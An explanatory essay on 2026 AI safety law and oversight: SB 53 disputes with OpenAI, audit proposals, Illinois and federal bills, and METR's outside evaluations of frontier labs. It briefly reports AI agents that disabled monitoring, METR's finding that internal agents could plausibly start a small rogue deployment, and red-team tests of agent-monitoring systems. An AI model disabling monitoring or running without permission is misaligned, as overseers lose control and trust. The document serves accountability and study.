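The first dispute began in February. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, argued that under OpenAI's framework, this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

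OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a high-risk model could also operate independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and that it had only indirect tests for such independence, not a definitive one. A lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group, found no ambiguity in the same documents. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

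A clearer case began in May, when OpenAI published a new framework in which it promised to rate each new model from one to three in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) found no such ratings for any of the three major releases that followed: the preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times during the year.

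OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and described the new document as an explanation of how its practices fit regulatory requirements. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the July hack had just illustrated.

If OpenAI never made the missing ratings, it seems to have broken its framework. If it made them and kept them private, it still had to publish a summary of the results. Its best defence is probably that the older assessments are equivalent, but this is hard to argue for a risk they don't cover. Three releases each lacked four ratings, so the maximum penalty could be $3 million if a court counted each release as a violation, or $12 million if it counted each missing rating.

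California sued OpenAI on November 16, though apparently not over the ratings. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta accused OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Boone reports claims of public nuisance and deception, but none under SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the conduct, which could cost it far more than SB 53's penalties. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

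The suit offers some evidence of how well mandated reporting is working. Ten months after SB 53 took effect, Bonta, who enforces it, complained that the true extent of the violations was still "unknown due to OpenAI's lack of transparency and misrepresentations". He had also needed to subpoena the company, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) describes.

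Some of the evidence Bonta cites comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, including its report about agents that disabled monitoring. This is how disclosure is supposed to lead to accountability, but it also gives the next company a reason to write less, since a voluntary account of a failure can end up in a complaint. US pilots get protection from penalties so that they aren't discouraged from reporting in this way.

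Enforcement also requires people who can read a system card critically. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta's office has planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". So far, a small nonprofit has done much of the visible work of checking developers' releases against their promises.

### Is mandated transparency enough?

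Supporters see publication as a first step. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than lawmakers can write detailed rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues agree that more should follow SB 53. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

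The OpenAI disputes support part of this case. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety policy risked only criticism, but now it may be breaking the law, and anyone can look for the breach. A legal duty also makes disclosure less of a competitive disadvantage, since rivals of similar size have to publish too.

#### Rules that companies write for themselves

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan and Forlini that companies can choose whatever rules they like, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it". This arrangement rewards vague promises. OpenAI promised numbered ratings in four named areas, so an outsider could see that they were missing. If it had promised only to "assess relevant risks appropriately", outsiders would have had no violation to identify, so a careful lawyer would now advise other developers to promise less.

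Two days after the lawsuit, the Governor of California published *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). In it, his administration recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. It also proposes wider incident reporting and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

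State standards would make vague frameworks less useful to companies, but officials would have to know what good practice is and keep up as it changes, which "trust but verify" was supposed to avoid. A narrower fix would be to let companies keep choosing their thresholds but require them to report in a set form, such as a numerical rating in each area for every release.

#### Companies below the thresholds

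The revenue and compute thresholds both leave gaps. A developer with $400 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations has to report incidents and publish basic facts, but does not need a safety framework or a summary of catastrophic risks. A company with $20 billion in revenue whose largest model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train has no duties under SB 53. Later training counts toward the total, so if the company used another 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train that model further, the total would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law would apply.

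Computing power is appealing as a threshold mainly because it is easy to measure, but it is only loosely related to danger. As methods improve, developers can get the same abilities with less computing power. California's legislature acknowledged in the text of SB 53 that smaller companies, or those behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The thresholds spare start-ups a good deal of paperwork. Lowering the revenue limit would probably add little expense and do little harm to safety if small developers had to provide only risk summaries.

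#### Fifty sets of rules

Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, think states should police harmful uses of AI within their borders and leave regulation of the national AI market to Congress. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), they argue that many state AI bills impose costs far beyond the state's borders, and that these costs outweigh the local benefits. They think such bills may therefore breach the US Constitution's limits on state interference with interstate commerce.

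So far the three frontier laws conflict less than this suggests. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center argues that together they form a coherent and surprisingly European regime. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. A developer can post the same framework for all three states. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), describes New York's 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's 15 days, but a company that meets the shorter deadline meets both.

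Developers duplicate work when they file the same incident with several offices, and they pay more than one fee. New York and Illinois allow officials to accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting in place of the state's own, as the law firm Davis Polk notes for New York. This could remove part of the duplication, but Congress or a federal agency would first have to create such rules. Meanwhile, the state laws may diverge. If California adopts its governor's proposals, developers there will have to meet standards that the state wrote, while New York and Illinois will still have developers write their own.

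## Third-party audits and what makes them reliable

The Midas Project could see that OpenAI had published no ratings for three of its releases, but it could not tell whether the ratings existed. An auditor could have asked OpenAI for them. In a third-party audit, an independent body reads confidential evidence and publishes a conclusion, and everyone else must decide how much to trust that conclusion.

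*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for auditing the companies that build frontier models. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would probably get more work if developers had to commission audits.

### From confidential evidence to a public conclusion

Suppose a developer announces that its filters block 99% of requests for help with making weapons. Readers can't tell which requests the developer tested, whether it threw out an earlier test with a worse result, or whether its customers get the same filters. Publishing the requests would answer the first question but also help people bypass the filters.

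Brundage and colleagues argue that publication isn't enough, partly because companies have good reasons to keep many safety details secret and partly because the details take expertise to interpret. Companies also have a conflict of interest, because they must judge whether a model is too dangerous to launch when they want to launch it soon. Outsiders who test public products learn nothing about models that a company uses only internally.

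In their plan, an audit of the filters would go roughly like this:

1. A contract sets the scope and the criteria, so that nobody can change the standard after seeing the results.
2. The developer gives the auditor access to the filters, its own test records and the staff who ran the tests, perhaps on company premises or on monitored laptops.
3. The auditor tries requests of its own choosing, repeats some of the developer's tests, and checks that customers get the same filters.
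4. The developer can correct factual errors in the draft. The auditor records its other objections and how it dealt with them.
5. The board and executives receive the full report, as regulators sometimes do. The public gets a summary or a redacted version, with the scope, the conclusion and the reasons for it.

An audit can be accurate about everything it covers and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, an auditor who tested only Anthropic's public products in 2025 could have found the weapons filters working properly while they were switched off for some of its contractors. Settings can also change after the audit, and parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may become dangerous when it is given tools and a long task. A company may also secure its public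 service well but leave the model's weights exposed to theft.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and decision-making. They also want an audit's conclusion to lapse when the facts behind it change.

### Four levels of assurance

A three-week test and a three-year inspection could both go by the name "audit". To keep them apart, Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, grades that state how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves:

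| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and some internal information about it | Most of what the company says about its practices |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of training logs, unredacted safety arguments, decision records, staff in several departments | That the parts it did not sample resemble those it did, and that the company is not actively deceiving it |
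| 3: high | Several years | All models, training data, relevant staff and major decisions as they happen | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4: very high | Continuous | The same, plus surprise inspections, tamper-evident records and hardware checks by several separate teams | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat |

A level 1 auditor might report that in three weeks it found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A level 2 auditor might report that it repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Both levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness, but a company could probably deceive the auditor if it tried. Level 4 is for cases where the audit must detect even determined cheating, such as checking an agreement on AI safety between the United States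 and China.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

In January 2026 only level 1 was achievable, and METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report was considered one of the first examples. Level 2 was expected to become feasible by the middle of the year and the two highest levels in 2027 at the earliest, but only with enough investment. Most outside evaluators at the time had no more access than ordinary users, and developers had a lot of influence over the timing, scope and publication of any deeper evaluation.

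The levels would make it easier to judge promises to hire an auditor, such as those under the White House Accord. Without them, a company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor who plans to do very little.

### An auditor for the auditors

Readers who can't see the evidence behind an audit can't easily tell a careful auditor from a careless one. After the energy company Enron collapsed, the US Congress responded to this problem in finance by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies.

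Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit body for AI. It would write auditing standards, with the government giving final approval. It would also certify auditors, inspect their work, and decertify those who did it badly. It might also run a public website listing each developer's policies, lead auditor and latest audit results.

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do the audits, because governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts and because no single institution should hold all the power over AI oversight. But they accept that private auditing without public supervision could create only the appearance of oversight.

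Auditors can't easily be independent when there are so few frontier developers. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees is a common warning sign. An AI auditor with six equally large clients would get about 17% from each, so it would exceed both limits even if it worked for every signatory of the Accord. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work. Many people qualified to do the audits also own shares in the companies. The plan would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs.

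### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (DLA Piper, 2026). Advocates wanted the same requirement in California and New York, but neither final law includes it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require each large frontier developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

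Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. In the dispute over OpenAI's ratings, an audit would have been useful because an auditor checking whether OpenAI had followed its framework would have asked for the ratings, and OpenAI would have had to produce them or explain why it couldn't.

An auditor who checks only whether a developer complies with its own framework has to accept that framework as written, so the audit may give developers another reason to make vague promises.

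Illinois allows developers to redact other documents for reasons such as protecting trade secrets and public safety. If developers redact their audit reports on the same grounds, readers might learn that a company departed from its framework but not how.

The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, about the estimated cost of an audit at level 2. A developer would therefore save little by skipping the audit, especially since the maximum rises for later violations, but it could save a good deal by choosing a cheap auditor.

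### Two federal proposals

Congress could replace the Illinois audit before it starts. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bipartisan *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in committee. A second draft bill, which Anthropic had been circulating confidentially to lawmakers, leaked in October. According to Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), both would override state laws on frontier AI, including the Illinois law.

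| | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: verification | Leaked draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the developer follow its framework? | Are its framework and safeguards good enough? | Do its models and practices pose a catastrophic risk? |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months | Every 180 days |
| Who approves the checker | Nobody, though it must have shown competence | Department of Commerce, by licence | Nobody, though it must register with the department |
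| May the developer pay? | Yes, if pay doesn't depend on the result | Yes, under conflict-of-interest rules still to come | Yes, if pay doesn't depend on the result |

#### The FRONTIER Act

The bill's compliance audit resembles the one in Illinois. It covers developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted records and speak to staff, but the developer may require the auditor to read documents on site and take no notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

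Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must also hire a licensed "independent verification organisation". The organisation judges whether the framework itself is adequate, so a vague framework would no longer be a safe choice. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Competent experts could easily disagree, because applying the test means weighing, for example, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic.

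Several of the bill's rules make it harder for a developer to bury bad news:

- The verifier sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't have it toned down first.
- If the developer limited the verifier's access in any important way, the report must say so.
- Officials can challenge a redaction, and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill creates, can read the hidden text before ruling on it.
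- If new information makes an earlier favourable finding invalid, the verifier has seven days to report this.

The Under Secretary can revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended a proper repair. But the bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless the victim proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few small organisations would risk approving a model that might later cause a billion dollars of damage, but this protection also reduces the legal risk for careless verifiers.

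#### The leaked draft

The leaked bill is a 37-page discussion draft that leaves some penalties blank. It never mentions Anthropic (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*), but the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, has since defended it publicly. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), evaluators would have to warn the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finding an imminent risk.

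Critics object that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to block and that it demands too little of evaluators. The draft has no licences, evaluators can certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". But Hashim thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, such as its rules on company security and on models that escape containment.

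The quality of the evaluators matters even more because the government would depend on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only way of seeing what happens inside the company. In the reply he quotes, Cimino said Anthropic would clarify that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. That would answer part of the criticism but leave the federal government without standards of its own.

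Developers as a group have so far favoured guidance over binding rules. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, has published initial best practices for third-party assessments, which Brundage and colleagues consider a promising early step. Its members would pay for many of the audits, so they have an interest in what the standards require.

### What a pass is worth

In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, 70 follow their safety rules and 30 break them. Those that follow the rules always pass their audits. An auditor who catches 60% of breaches will fail 18 of the 30 rule-breakers and pass the other 12. Of the 82 developers that pass, 70 follow the rules, so a pass raises a reader's confidence that a developer follows its rules from 70% to about 85%.

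If 30 of 100 developers are in breach, an auditor who catches only 10% of breaches fails three and passes 97. A pass then raises confidence that a developer is compliant from 70% to just 72%, although the certificate may look the same as one from a more thorough auditor.

In general, if a share *c* of developers comply and the auditor catches a share *d* of breaches:

*confidence after a pass = c / (c + (1 − c)(1 − d))*

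If 70% of developers comply, an auditor has to catch and report about 88% of breaches for a pass to give 95% confidence that a developer complies. An auditor who notices 60% of breaches but reports only half of them has an effective rate of 30%, and a pass from that auditor gives about 77% confidence.

If readers can't tell the two original auditors apart and think a developer is equally likely to have hired either, any pass gives them about 78% confidence. A developer that paid extra for the strict auditor gets no more credit than one that hired the lax auditor, and it runs a greater risk of failing. This could start the race to the bottom that Bullock fears. Assurance levels and licences would help by showing readers which kind of auditor a developer had hired.

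### Who pays the auditor

Both federal proposals forbid developers from paying auditors more for a favourable result. This sensible rule doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because an auditor may still hope the client will hire it again next year. Brundage and colleagues consider this risk urgent enough to call for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors.

The best evidence on how much it matters who pays the auditor comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain polluting plants had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

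In one experiment, about half of 473 plants were randomly assigned to a new audit system. The regulator's programme chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff went back to some of these plants to repeat the auditor's measurements, and in the second year auditors also earned more for accurate readings. The other plants kept the old system, in which each plant picked and paid its own auditor.

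Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. If every plant they reported as over the limit really was, the auditors caught about 12% of breaches. The regulator would then have learned almost nothing from the audits, because a pass would have raised the chance that a plant complied only from 41% to 44%.

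Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. For particulates, a fall of that size would raise the chance that a reported pass was true from 44% to roughly 80%. Because better audits had made it riskier to pollute, plants also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction among the worst polluters.

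The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and bonuses together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. Pollution is also easier to audit than AI safety, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney again, whereas no instrument can measure whether a developer's framework is adequate.

Some of the package could still work for AI. A levy on large developers could pay for audits, and an oversight body could assign the auditors, perhaps at random from those with the right skills. A second team could repeat a sample of the first team's tests. The FRONTIER Act already lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings, much like Gujarat's repeat measurements, but the developer would still choose its regular verifier. The threat of losing a licence is also weaker than it sounds,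 because an inadequate safeguard may not cause a visible disaster for years.

### Audits of hiring tools in New York City

The audits above concern catastrophic risks and the companies that build frontier models. A rejected job candidate is more likely to benefit from a law like New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023. It bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

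The auditor's main job is to calculate impact ratios for sex and for race or ethnicity. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool shortlists 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool.

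The audit covers only the tool, not the rest of the hiring process. If the tool shortlists men and women at the same rate, the published ratio will be 1 even if recruiters later remove more women than men from the shortlist.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

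The study could not show that most employers were breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, the tool's output must be the only factor in the decision, count for more than any other factor, or override a conclusion that people reached. An employer whose recruiters also read the applications can decide that its tool falls outside the law. It then needs no audit, and it doesn't have to tell anyone how it reached that decision.

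A missing audit could mean that the employer uses no such tool, that it uses one the law doesn't cover, or that it is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Employers' discretion to decide whether the law applies to them may also have skewed the published audits, nearly all of which reported impact ratios above 0.8. An employer that expected a bad result had a good reason to decide that the law did not apply. The published audits may therefore provide little information about the tools that most needed checking.

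New York City's enforcement of the law missed potential violations. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the enforcing agency, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The department relied mostly on complaints but had received only two in about two years. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to ask about automated hiring tools, three-quarters of their test calls did not reach the right place. Many candidates would never have called, because an employer that decides the law doesn't cover it doesn't have to tell them it uses a tool.

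Frontier developers have less room to decide that an audit law doesn't apply to them. Illinois bases its thresholds on revenue and computing power, which officials can check more easily than how much a recruiter relied on a score. Developers have more discretion over what their frameworks promise, so a problem is more likely to go unnoticed because the framework is weak than because no audit took place.

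## Outside evaluators with access to confidential information

An outside evaluator is an independent group that a developer allows to test its models or read its confidential information. Illinois will require audits of frontier developers starting in 2028, but some developers already voluntarily let outsiders examine their records. METR, a nonprofit, has carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

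Because METR comes by invitation, it has to negotiate with each developer over what it may see and publish. The terms have varied a good deal:

| Published | Subject | What METR could use | The company's power over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic's pilot risk report | Full report, written answers, one staff interview | Review before publication |
| May 2026 | AI agents inside four companies | The companies' best internal models and confidential information | No approval, but each company could redact its own information or leave |
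| September 1, 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | Test scores, a questionnaire, one interview, ten working days with the model | Could edit the summary |
| October 20, 2026 | Misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report | Confidential examples as well as the public report | Could veto publication |
| November 5, 2026 | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Internal data, about 15 staff interviews | Could redact confidential information, but METR could disclose that it had |

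METR's independence from Anthropic varied. Anthropic could not block the public report in May, but it could edit a summary in September and veto a review in October. The September summary was a special case because METR wrote it for Anthropic's system card and approved the edited version (METR, 2026).

### Reviews of Anthropic's own reports

In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains how METR checked this argument. Anthropic gave the evaluators the unredacted report, its staff's internal review, samples of data from earlier safety tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds.

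METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions for the company to confirm or deny. One was that Anthropic had told METR about any surprising feature that would substantially change what the model could do. Another was that it had not withheld anything else researchers would consider essential. A checklist like this makes it harder to mislead an evaluator by omission, because the company would have to give a false answer to hide something.

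To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact them privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one employee and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

Anthropic first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

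METR agreed that the risk was low, but listed three significant and nine minor problems with the argument. An earlier draft had listed six significant and 17 minor problems, many of which Anthropic had fixed. A nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic review METR's text before publication. METR understood informally that the purpose of this review was to prevent leaks, not to approve its conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes. METR acknowledged that its methods would not have held up against a developer trying to game the evaluation.

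#### Checking the redactions

METR could also tell readers whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable. It found that the redactions in the 2025 report were fairly small, marked in the right places and justified on balance. METR (2026) later reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and examined five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of these four contained no intellectual property, although the information was commercially sensitive.

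An outside review of redactions covers only information that a company has written into a report and then removed. Anthropic's February 2026 section on automated research relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey, but it summarised them without marking any redactions for METR to assess. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not judge whether leaving out this evidence was appropriate.

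METR found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic planned to revise the section, and METR published both its review of the original and an updated review, so readers could see what had needed fixing.

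### A pilot with four companies

In its May 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR made its own assessment instead of reviewing a company's argument. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which the agents would keep running without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to stop.

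Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full written reasoning, and information about how its staff used and monitored AI. According to METR (2026), the evidence also included results from six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their confidential facts METR could publish. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after reading their comments.

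METR acknowledged that this arrangement "was not designed to provide robust accountability". A company could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its confidential information. If six companies had joined, and one of the two with alarming results had left, readers would have seen one alarming result among five companies and would not have known that a sixth had taken part.

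The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned these changes only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

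METR said that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this influenced the pilot's design and smaller decisions during it. A commenter on METR's post went further, concluding that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR stands by its findings but wants clearer standards for what future assessors should see and publish.

Some companies have also let evaluators attack their safeguards. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, that tested the systems each company uses to monitor its own AI agents. Both exercises found new weaknesses. Evaluators would have been very unlikely to find these by reading company documents, because the companies didn't yet know about them.

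### Working inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to stronger independent assessment, and on October 15 it described what this would involve. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team has six people with company equipment and workspace, but that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

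Anthropic wants outside evaluators to see information it considers too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, and to report their evidence and conclusions to the public. It is working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in a company they evaluate.

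Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, considers evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests important to a good evaluation, as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Tests are difficult to repeat when the company has redacted the data behind them.

Five days after the announcement, METR published the review that Anthropic had the right to veto. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

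The outside evaluators saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic evidently didn't use its veto to keep criticism out of this review. But a veto can also block an entire review, and the public has no way to know how many reviews went unpublished.

### The November assessment

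METR next reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because faster development leaves everyone less time to find and fix problems in the models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work from August 12 to October 29. METR studied Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

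*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR received test scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received the chance to try those models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, if the rate had doubled from 1 to 2, it would have reached only 1.2 without AI.

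#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any confidential information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on the redacted information. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions".

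METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing the confidential information. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who read it might have reached a different conclusion.

METR's main estimate, based on a combined score from many benchmarks, was a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work.

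A rate of 1.1 would be barely noticeable, while 2.9 would mean nearly three years of progress in one year. METR settled on about two partly because of evidence that readers could not see, so the report narrows this wide range only for readers who trust METR's judgement. Brinsa reports that METR itself said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

#### A public estimate and a private one

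METR had also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, so it could compare it with the public version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

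METR used the private figures to calculate the speed-up implied by one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and got 1.97. It thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by writing "roughly two" instead of "less than two".

Anthropic did think the true figure was probably below two, so the public statement was not exactly false, but it made an uncertain estimate sound like a definite no. Readers could not have learned this from the public report, and METR did not tell them until at least two months later.

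The difference also affects how people should read Anthropic's safety thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Confidential access can thus help outsiders show that a company is closer to its own warning threshold than the public might have thought, even when they agree that the risks are low.

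#### Parliament asks for the full report

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on November 27. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne asked for METR's complete assessment by December 4, or an explanation of each redaction.

White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on the day of the deadline. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. She gave one general reason for all the redactions, which was that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. She accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

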